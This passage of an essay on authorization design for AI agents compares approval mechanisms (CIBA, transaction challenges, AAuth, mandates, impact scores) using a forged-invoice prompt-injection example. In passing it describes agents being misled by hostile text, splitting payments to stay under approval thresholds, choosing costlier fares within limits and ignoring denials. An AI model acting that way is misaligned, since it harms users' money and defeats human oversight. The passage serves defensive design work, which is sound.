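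In CIBA, the client requests approval, but an assistant that mistakes the forged invoice for a genuine one has no reason to do so. The payment service is better placed to detect the problem because it can check Ana's payment history and find that she has never paid this account, but CIBA gives it no way to start an approval.

Kasselman and colleagues suggest CIBA for approvals in their draft but admit that it fits poorly when confirmation is needed in the middle of a task. Lombardo, a co-author of the draft, explains in *Assembly Required* that CIBA requests come from the client, whereas the service needs to be able to demand approval while an agent is working. The minutes by Stride and Richer record some debate in June over whether applications should handle these later approvals themselves, as a bank does when it sends its own notification before a large transfer. That works without a new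 standard, but an agent that uses 20 services would have to handle 20 different procedures.

The draft by Rosomakho and colleagues, published the same month, is meant to fill the gap. It lets the service answer a request with a transaction authorization challenge, which is a signed statement of the action that needs approval. In version B, the €480 payment would go as follows.

1. The payments agent asks the payment service to make the payment and indicates that it can pass on a challenge.
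2. The service sees the new account, holds back the payment and returns a challenge signed with its own key. The challenge contains the payment details, a transaction number, a reason, an expiry time and the authorization server that should decide.
3. The payments agent passes the challenge to the assistant, which passes it to the client, in this case an app on Ana's phone. Neither agent may change it or replace it with a description of its own.
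4. The app verifies the signature. It can show Ana the payment at this point, so that she can stop before the authorization server learns about it.
5. The app sends the challenge to the authorization server, which verifies it, determines who has to approve and asks that person.
6. After the approval, the server issues an access token for this payment with the same transaction number. It may narrow the permission in the challenge but not broaden it.
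7. The token goes back through the agents to the payment service, which compares it with the challenge and the payment before it pays.

The agents still carry the challenge and the resulting token, but they cannot alter either without invalidating a signature, provided the token is signed. If an agent fails to pass on the challenge, the payment does not go through. The challenge can also name the agent that made the request. The server then has to tie the token to that agent so that no other agent can use the approval.

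The approver can be someone other than the person the agent works for. If Ana's assistant asked for a colleague's file, the server could send the approval request to the colleague. In a company, it could send one to a manager before an agent changes a live system.

The draft leaves some protections to the service. It recommends single-use tokens for high-impact actions but does not require them. Its sample challenge, for a £5,000 payment, names the recipient as Example Ltd but omits the account number. A screen built from those fields would not reveal the forged account, so the payment service would have to add the number.

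The service and the authorization server must also already trust each other, as in identity chaining. Every agent in the chain needs a route to a client that can handle the challenge, and the payments company might not have one for Ana. The June text is a first version, so the details may change.

### Approval in other designs

Niyikiza's attenuating tokens have no approval mechanism. The draft leaves approval to a later extension and lists what that extension should define: how a token marks an action as needing approval, which data the approver signs, how a service checks that the approval is recent, and whose approval counts. Some actions might need approval from two out of three approvers.

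The extension would also have to define what happens to an approval requirement when an agent derives a narrower token. The child token should be able to add a requirement but not drop one, because an approval requirement is a limit like any other. Suppose Ana's root token requires her approval for payments over €400. If the assistant could derive a token for exactly €480 without that requirement, the new token would permit fewer payments but would let the agent make one that previously needed Ana's approval.

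In AAuth, the person server is the approval channel, and the person can question the agent before deciding. In one example, the user asks why the agent needs write access to a calendar, and the agent replies that it has to create an invitation. The agent could also respond by asking for less access. Hardt recommends at most five rounds of questions and treats the agent's answers as untrusted. Ana could use this to ask where the account number came from. If the agent truthfully answered that it came from an email that morning, that could help her more than a polished justification.

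How much the person approving a request can rely on it depends on its source. An outside service signs its own description of the access. For actions that no outside service controls, such as writing a local file, the agent describes the action to the person server, which replies "granted" or "denied". No other system checks this reply as it would a token, so a denial stops the agent only if the agent obeys it.

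AAuth can also pass on a merchant's request for payment approval. The agent sends the address of the merchant's confirmation page to the person server, which forwards it to the user. She confirms on that page, and the agent learns the outcome from the merchant. The person server reports only whether the request reached her.

The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, records approvals as signed mandates. If the shopper is present, the merchant prepares a cart with the items and the price, and the shopper signs a cart mandate for it. If the shopper will be absent, she signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a maximum price. The signature lets others check later what she agreed to without relying on the agent's account.

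A cart mandate would only partly help Ana, because the merchant supplies the details and in her case the merchant is the forger. If the forger can register under a name similar to Northside Paper's, Ana might sign a genuine mandate for a fraudulent sale. An intent mandate is closer to her original instruction about invoices than to a fresh approval, so it too could allow payment of a forged invoice that meets all her conditions.

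| Design | Who describes the action | Where the answer goes | What the approval covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA | The client | Authorization server | The requested permission, until the tokens expire |
| Transaction challenge | The service, with its signature | Authorization server | One action; single use recommended |
| AAuth, outside service | The service, with reasons from the agent | Person server | Access for the life of the token |
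| AAuth, local action | The agent | Person server, then the agent | The named action, if the agent complies |
| Attenuating tokens | Left to an extension | Left to an extension | Left to an extension |
| Cart mandate | The merchant | Into a mandate the shopper signs | One cart at one price |

The transaction challenge seems to fit the forged invoice case best. The payment service can compare the account in the request with the accounts Ana has paid before, and it has no stake in whether the invoice gets paid.

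### Scoring which actions need a person

A service that can demand approval needs a rule for when to do so. *Bounded Agents* calculates an impact score for each action:

```
I(a) = wρ · ρ(a) + wβ · Bl(a) + wσ · Se(a)
```

Here ρ(a) is how irreversible the action is, Bl(a) is how much it could affect, and Se(a) is how sensitive the data is. Each lies between 0 and 1, and the three weights set their relative importance. If the score exceeds a threshold θ, the gateway requires an approval token.

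All the numbers in the following example are assumed. The weights are 0.5 for irreversibility, 0.3 for reach and 0.2 for sensitivity, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Action | Irreversibility | Reach | Sensitivity | Score | Approval needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.11 | No |
| Pay €480 to a known supplier account | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.42 | No |
| Pay €480 to a new account | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.62 | Yes |

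The last score is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. The payment to a known account scores lower because a real supplier would probably refund a mistake. Only the last payment, which is the forged one, would interrupt Ana.

This result depends on the operator treating payments to known and new accounts as different actions. Muruaga's model sets each action's reach in advance, in a profile, and generally leaves details such as the payee to other checks. With a single profile for all payments, the operator would have to interrupt Ana for every invoice or for none.

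The weights matter as well. If all three were equal, the payment to the new account would score 0.53, so a threshold of 0.55 would let it through. Muruaga describes two ways to choose the weights and one to choose the threshold. Experts can rank a set of actions, and the operator looks for weights that produce nearly the same ranking, with a Kendall's τ of at least 0.8, where 1 means perfect agreement. An organisation with records of past incidents can estimate the weights from those. To set the threshold, the operator tries different values until fewer than 1% of actions wrongly run without human approval and the approval burden stays below 15%.

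These are targets, not results. Whether an operator can meet both may depend on which actions it counts. If Ana's assistant reads 40 messages and requests four payments, sending her all four for approval is a burden of about 9% of its 44 actions. For an agent that only makes payments, the same four approvals would be a burden of 100%.

Each action is also scored separately, so an agent could avoid approval by splitting a large payment into several that each score below the threshold. Muruaga relies on cumulative budgets to limit this, so the approval rule must be combined with a cumulative budget.

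### Approval fatigue

People who receive many requests for approval tend to stop reading them. Suppose Ana has to approve every invoice on her phone, and the first 30 are genuine. She gets used to approving them, and when the thirty-first is forged, she may approve it without looking at the account number. The system would then have a valid, signed, single-use approval for the forged payment, and the log would record that Ana had authorized it.

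How often this would happen is hard to estimate from CIBA, AAuth and the transaction challenge, because they are specifications and none includes a user study. The simulated approvals in Muruaga's tests show how much work an approval can save from failure, but not whether anyone would read the request. A high approval rate among real users would not show whether they read the requests either, because most requests may deserve approval. A better test would change the account number in a few requests and count how many people refuse them.

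The usual reply is to send a person only the high-impact actions, as the score above does. This seems right but incomplete. Ana has more reason to examine two requests a month, both about new accounts, than 30 about routine payments. But she then depends on the rule that selects which actions she sees. The forged invoice would never reach her if the assistant had already added the forger's account to her list of known suppliers.

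AAuth reduces the number of requests in other ways. Its missions let a person approve a task once, and Hardt recommends that the person server remember earlier decisions within a mission so it doesn't have to ask again about the same service and scope. This saves effort at little risk when an agent is reading a calendar, but it could defeat the purpose of asking for approval when the agent is making payments. If the scope is just "payments", Ana's approval of the first genuine invoice would also cover the forged one.

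The person server can also group requests. One page showing the four genuine invoices and the forged one might help Ana more than five separate notifications, because she could compare them. She would need to be able to refuse one and approve the rest, and each approved payment would still need its own limits.

Reading carefully is not enough if the screen leaves out the relevant fact. Ana would probably approve "€480 to Northside Paper" even if she read it carefully. She would be more likely to stop if the screen also showed that this account is new and that her last payment to Northside Paper went to a different one. The payment service has that information, but the assistant may have only the forged invoice.

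The sample challenge from Rosomakho and colleagues expires after five minutes, so if Ana is in a meeting, the payment fails and the agent has to start again. A longer time limit would help, but an agent working overnight would still stop at the first unusual invoice. The server could ask someone else, but a colleague who has never dealt with Northside Paper may be no better than the assistant at recognising its account. Operators may be tempted to raise the threshold to restore the agent's speed, but that would remove the check on the payments that most need it.

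## Choosing between single-hop and multi-hop authorization

The number of hops does not determine which protections a system needs. The forged invoice can cost Ana €480 in version A, where only one agent acts. A chain of five agents that only read public web pages could do little harm, even without any approval. South treats consent fatigue, work that continues after the user has left, trust between companies and repeated delegation as separate use cases, and a system can have any one of these problems without the others.

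No standard explains how to choose. The closest guidance is Surapani and colleagues' advice on what a small deployment can postpone. For one agent with preconfigured tools inside one organisation, they consider agent identity and an enforcement point essential and audit records important. They consider explicit delegation, narrowing, task-related time limits and limits on combined actions less urgent. Postponing narrowing makes sense because there is no second agent to receive a narrower token. Postponing limits on combined actions is harder to defend, since a single agent that can read a confidential file and send mail can already leak the file.

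### Three delegation flows

Surapani and colleagues also distinguish three delegation flows by who makes the decision when an agent tries to act, and match each flow to a level of risk.

| Flow | Who decides when the agent acts | Main weakness | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-mediated | The agent, within the limits of the token it carries | A misled agent can misuse whatever the token permits | Low risk: reading, with narrow tokens and a log |
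| Server-mediated | The service or a gateway, which examines both the agent and the user | Agents, identity providers and services need common formats | Medium risk |
| Owner-mediated | The person, or a policy authority, just before the action | Interruptions, and requests that are hard to understand | High risk: messages to outsiders, permission changes, payments, deletions and software deployments |

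One task can use all three flows. Ana's assistant could read her mail with a narrow token, the payment service could check each amount and account, and Ana could use her phone to decide about new accounts.

Following the table literally would send every payment to Ana, including the four genuine invoices, although only payments to new accounts need her attention. Rating all reading as low risk is also too simple, because reading lets in hostile text and is the first step in a leak. Surapani and colleagues derived the tiers by comparing designs and did not test them.

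### Six questions

The following procedure synthesizes the designs and tests described so far and is not a standard. Questions 1 to 3 concern how authority moves, so questions 2 and 3 don't apply to a system with one agent and no handover. Questions 4 to 6 apply to every system.

1. Does authority change hands after the person's grant? If one agent uses the grant itself, the authorization code flow and a short-lived token for one service are enough, however often the model runs. If another principal gains access, even through a copied token, each handover needs a narrower permission and a record of both parties.

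2. Does the chain leave one trust domain? Inside one domain, an authorization server can narrow each token through token exchange and refuse further exchanges after a cancellation. Between domains, the operators need identity chaining, and an auditor who does not want to rely on either server needs a signed record of the scope at each hop. Tokens that agents narrow offline suit handovers that must work while a server is unreachable, provided the root token expires soon or services check a revocation list.

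3. Is the chain known before the task starts? If it is, the operator can set each agent's permissions in advance, and a transaction token can keep the details constant. If agents choose helpers and services as they go, nobody can write that list. An intent record then gives the operator one thing to cancel and gives reviewers something to compare later requests with. Because that comparison is unreliable, the agents also need firm limits on where they can send data and money.

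4. Does any agent both read untrusted text and hold the power to write or pay? If so, an enforcement point outside the model should limit what can follow the reading, through rules about combinations of actions or about details such as the payee. Giving the reading to one agent and the paying to another does not change the answer, because the agents exchange text.

5. Can someone undo the worst action the agent's permissions allow? If so, a log and a tested way of reversing mistakes may be enough. If not, the action needs approval through a channel outside the chain, and the service should check for revocation just before acting.

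6. Is the person present? If so, the service can send a transaction challenge to the person's phone. If not, the operator has to choose beforehand whether to hold the action, ask a named substitute or refuse. Broad permission granted in advance is no replacement for approval, so it should cover only actions that someone can reverse.

Question 5 covers every action the permissions allow, including those the developer doesn't expect. An agent that only needs to create one kind of record may hold a token that can also delete records, in which case the worst action is deletion. "Undo" also has to be realistic. A bank might recover a mistaken payment on the same day but not after a month, so an error that nobody would notice for a month counts as irreversible.

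Narrowing permissions and requiring separate approval address different problems, so a system may need only one of them. Agents that pass each other reversible bookkeeping work need narrower permissions at each handoff but may not need approval. Approval is necessary for an agent that works alone and sends messages to customers, but that agent has no other agent to pass a narrower token to.

### One agent with four kinds of authority

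In a design by the cloud consultancy Sakura Sky, a single agent needs separate approval. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026) describes an employee's assistant that uses four MCP servers. For each server, Stevens decides whose authority the call should carry.

| Server | Whose authority | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Company documents | The employee's | The company's backend program obtains a token for this server and passes it to the agent with the query |
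| Company email | The employee who approves the message | The agent proposes a message; after approval, the backend obtains a token and sends it |
| BigQuery, Google's data warehouse | The agent's own | The agent reads a fixed set of tables under its own identity |
| A vendor's ticketing system | The employee's | The employee consents at the vendor, and a Google service stores the token |

The agent never holds a mail token. If hostile text in a document leads it to try to send the document to a stranger, it can only propose the message, and the employee can refuse. The agent also cannot read documents the employee can't, as long as the document server enforces its own access rules.

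Strictly counted, the backend adds a hop when it gives the agent a document token, but no second agent is involved. The email needs approval under question 5, because nobody can recall it once an outsider has read it. A narrower mail token would not have helped much, because any token that lets the agent message customers also lets it send them a bad message.

Some risk remains because, as Stevens warns, whoever controls the backend can now act on the company's servers as any recently active employee. The arrangement is still an improvement, since the backend runs fixed code and does not take instructions from documents. Stevens's article describes the design but does not measure how many attacks it would stop.

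### Five systems

The next table applies the questions to five typical systems. A dash means that the question does not arise.

| System | 1. Handover? | 2. Leaves the domain? | 3. Chain known? | 4. Untrusted text and power? | 5. Reversible? | 6. Person present? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar assistant | No | – | – | Yes | Yes, unless it invites outsiders | Usually | Single-hop grant, enforcement point |
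| Coding agent with helpers | No | – | – | Yes | Yes, inside the sandbox | Sometimes | Single-hop grant, sandbox |
| Fixed expense workflow | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, across the chain | Yes, until money leaves | No | Narrowing by one server, an independent check of amounts |
| Overnight support agent | No | – | – | Yes | Partly | No | Single-hop grant, intent record, held actions |
| Flight bought through another company | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Often not | At the time of payment | Narrowing, intent record, limits on combinations, approval |

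Single-hop authorization suffices for a calendar assistant that can read and change one person's calendar. Outsiders write some of the invitations it reads, but a token for the calendar cannot open salary records or send ordinary mail. The enforcement point should block adding outside guests to events by default, because adding a guest may send them the event's text. After such a refusal, Surapani and colleagues would show the user the blocked call and let them allow it once, narrow it or confirm the refusal. This produces far fewer questions than asking before every change.

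The coding agent also needs only one grant. Its helpers share one credential and one sandbox, a closed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer. They are therefore a single principal, and giving each helper a narrower token would add little protection. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends sandboxes for agents that run on a user's own machine. An agent that runs under a developer's account can impersonate the developer and use all of the developer's access.

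The sandbox should contain the source code but no production passwords, release keys or settings for other agents. If the developer reviews changes before they leave the sandbox, mistakes inside it are easy to reverse. The log will not record which helper made a change, which is usually acceptable. Once a helper needs a release key that the others should not have, it needs its own credential and sandbox, which changes the answer to question 1.

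In the expense workflow, one agent reads receipts, a second checks them against company policy and a third posts them to the ledger. The steps never change and one authorization server covers them all, so each claim can have a token limited to one employee, amount and account. An intent record would add little, since the workflow already defines the purpose and an accountant can reverse a wrong entry. The workflow is most vulnerable before the token is issued. If a doctored receipt makes the first agent read €90 as €900, the token will authorize the wrong amount. Comparing receipts with card statements would catch this, but a more complex delegation chain would not. A manager can approve the reimbursements in one batch before they are paid.

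The overnight agent that answers support tickets has no one to delegate to, but someone must still decide whose authority it uses. For an agent that acts on its own behalf, Lombardo recommends OAuth's client credentials grant, in which a program authenticates as itself and no user takes part. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta and two other companies, would make this easier for platforms that host many agents. An outside service agrees once to trust the platform, which then vouches for each new agent, so administrators don't have to register each one separately. The service's own policy determines what each agent may access. Carleton and colleagues call the draft exploratory and leave access on behalf of a user out of scope. An agent that works for a particular employee should therefore use ordinary delegation,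 so that the employee's name and limits stay in the token.

The agent's permission has to last all night, although each token should last only minutes. An intent record is therefore useful here even without delegation. McGuinness defends such records in *Mission Architecture on AAuth* because authority has to outlive individual tokens and approval delays. An operator can cancel the record during the night, and refunds can wait in a queue for approval while the agent continues with other tickets.

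Operators can test cancellation with a scenario from Surapani and colleagues. A user authorizes an agent to query a database for one hour but cancels after 45 minutes. A query at minute 50 must fail even if the agent has stored its credentials, and queries before the cancellation must have succeeded. Operators also need a rule for queries still running when the cancellation arrives.

Surapani and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, with a limit of $1,500. A booking agent finds a fare of $847. If another company runs that agent, the system needs identity chaining between the two domains and a token limited to this fare and airline. An intent record is also useful because the task can change as fares change. The ticket may not be refundable, so the user should approve the exact charge.

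Even then, the user may not get the cheapest flight. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to represent how a request for the "cheapest flight" becomes a charge of exactly $847. The payment fields in RFC 9396 can express the amount and the airline, but not that no cheaper flight exists. A booking agent could therefore choose a $1,400 fare over a cheaper one and stay within the $1,500 limit. The user could catch this on an approval screen only if it also showed the alternatives, preferably from a source other than the booking agent.

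### Existing standards or new protocols?

Lombardo, who helped write the AIMS draft, argues that developers face an "assembly gap" rather than a lack of standards. In this view, an agent is another running program with an identity, and the authorization code flow, token exchange and identity chaining already cover most of what it needs. The group's rule is to reuse existing standards where they work and identify a gap where none does.

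NIST reaches a similar position by looking at current mistakes, most of which are long-standing. People give agents their passwords, and developers leave long-lived keys in configuration files and logs. Short-lived tokens restricted to one service are already available and would prevent much of the resulting damage. A company that waited for a new protocol would leave its most common weaknesses open.

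Lombardo also points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Snowflake now let programs authenticate through existing identity standards instead of fixed API keys. This is good evidence that the standards can identify an agent to one service, but much weaker evidence that they can handle delegation, since authenticating this way doesn't require a second agent.

Lombardo lists approval during a task and the use of transaction tokens across domains as real gaps. NIST expects existing standards to "need to evolve" and finds consumer cases harder than company ones, because a business has little control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Combining existing standards is therefore most convincing for one hop, or for several hops inside one company, and least convincing for version B, where Ana is a consumer and another company runs the payments agent.

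The opposite position is that agents need a protocol designed for them. AAuth, for example, replaces OAuth's browser redirects with signed requests. McGuinness, despite having written an extension to OAuth, said AAuth looks like the better foundation for anyone starting from scratch. But few companies are, and an agent couldn't stop using OAuth until every service it calls supported the new protocol.

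*Overlaying Governance*, by two researchers at Huawei, raises the more specific objection that an OAuth token's contents stay fixed once the server has issued it, while an agent can come up with actions that nobody listed. The objection is weaker for tokens that last a few minutes, because the server can change the contents each time it issues a replacement. However, short-lived tokens require more requests to the server.

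The Huawei researchers also propose keeping existing systems and adding delegation rules on top of a company's access policies, without rewriting those policies. The company's authorization system evaluates the added rules at each request. For example, a rule might let an agent read an employee's mailbox only from inside the corporate network. This compromise looks attractive where one company controls all the policies, but two companies would still have to agree on what the added rules mean. Niyikiza's attenuating tokens are another compromise, since they require a new format and new checks but start from a token that an OAuth server issues.

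The two sides are converging on some of the same work. In February, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) invited comments on how existing standards might need to change for agents. In September, the OAuth working group held several meetings to examine whether its long-standing assumptions still hold, according to Flanagan's *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (2026). Flanagan stresses that discussing a proposal there does not amount to adopting it. By December, Hardt's AAuth had become an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, Flanagan reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (2026). A second proposal, by Rosenberg and White, is also called AAuth but would extend OAuth, so a company that tells its suppliers to "support AAuth" would have to say which one it means.

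Published standards are the safer default for systems being built now. Draft formats are worth the risk at a handover that existing standards cannot protect, if the developer can replace them later without rebuilding the rest of the system. Surapani and colleagues found in August that no combination of standards covered the whole problem, so a chain between companies will need some custom work.

#### Whether hops are the right thing to count

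Hops arguably deserve less attention. The forged invoice works against a single agent, as do most of the attacks in Muruaga's benchmarks. Those cases all combine untrusted text with a consequential permission. NIST adds that an agent with strictly limited access may still gain more by finding a forgotten credential or exploiting a software flaw. A delegation record would not show a hop in that case, because nobody delegated the extra access.

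An operator with limited time should first look for agents that read strangers' text and can do something irreversible, whether they act alone or in a chain. But this check would miss some failures caused by hops between agents, which can happen without hostile text or an irreversible action. For example, a summary can omit a limit the user set, a cancellation can fail to reach the last agent, and a log can name the wrong party.

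### The cost of building too much

Every added check takes time. Surapani and colleagues expect a session to involve dozens or hundreds of tool calls, and estimate that a full check of the task, the chain and the source of each argument could take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. Checking 200 calls at 100 milliseconds each would add 20 seconds. That delay hardly matters in a job that runs overnight, but it would annoy someone waiting for a meeting to appear in a calendar.

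One proposal is to run a quick check on familiar, low-risk calls and a full check on everything else. An attacker could then target the sorting itself by provoking many borderline calls, which would use up the system's capacity for full checks.

The operator of a tool also has to verify chains and enforce detailed limits, while most of the benefit goes to the user and the company at the start of the chain. Surapani and colleagues compare this with website certificates and email authentication, which spread slowly for the same reason. If a design depends on every tool supporting a new token format, the last few tools may therefore take a long time to adopt it.

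Too much control can make a company less safe. If registering an agent takes weeks, employees will connect one with a shared key and tell nobody. Surapani and colleagues call this a shadow agent. The company cannot revoke the agent's access because it does not know the agent exists. NIST likewise concludes that, for consumers, the secure path also has to be the easy one. A simple grant can protect more than a verifiable five-hop chain if the chain is so hard to use that people avoid it.

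Unnecessary approval requests cause approval fatigue, which NIST compares to attacks in which a thief with a stolen password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve". Requiring approval for reversible actions therefore makes approval a weaker safeguard for payments.

### Signs that a system has outgrown its design

The answers to the six questions change as a system grows, often without anyone intending it. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent approved to read a calendar that later gains access to email, files or payments. The answer to question 5 is now different, even though nobody has changed the agent's code. They recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool, changes a tool's description or lets the agent delegate.

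Some agents make such changes themselves, by installing a plugin, connecting to a new MCP server or starting an unregistered helper, so the chain is no longer known in advance. Surapani and colleagues suggest tying an agent's credentials to a fingerprint of its configuration, including its instructions and tool list. Any change to the configuration would invalidate the credentials and require new authorization. This would be strict for a coding agent, which may install packages all day. Such an agent probably belongs in a sandbox where its changes have little effect.

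Another test is to ask "whose token is it?" about any request that reaches the last service (Trent, 2026, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*). In a single-hop system, the log should show both the user and the agent. If it shows only a shared company account, either authority was transferred without a record or the agent never had its own identity. A single-hop design is also no longer enough when developers copy a token to a second program because the first is too slow, or when one agent begins to serve several users with different permissions.

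Surapani and colleagues offer a checklist of eight questions to answer before deployment, each with evidence such as a log excerpt or a test result. Several also apply to systems already in use. Can the system itself trace a payment to a named person, or does an employee have to reconstruct the path by hand? Does cancelling a task stop calls that are already waiting? Can a reviewer read a sub-agent's permissions and see that they are narrower than its parent's?

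They expect most deployments to fail on two of the eight. One is whether any permission depends on the model accurately reporting its intentions. The other is whether two tools that are harmless separately could together disclose more than the task requires, and whether anything limits that combination. A single agent can fail both, and so can a chain in which every token correctly narrows permissions.
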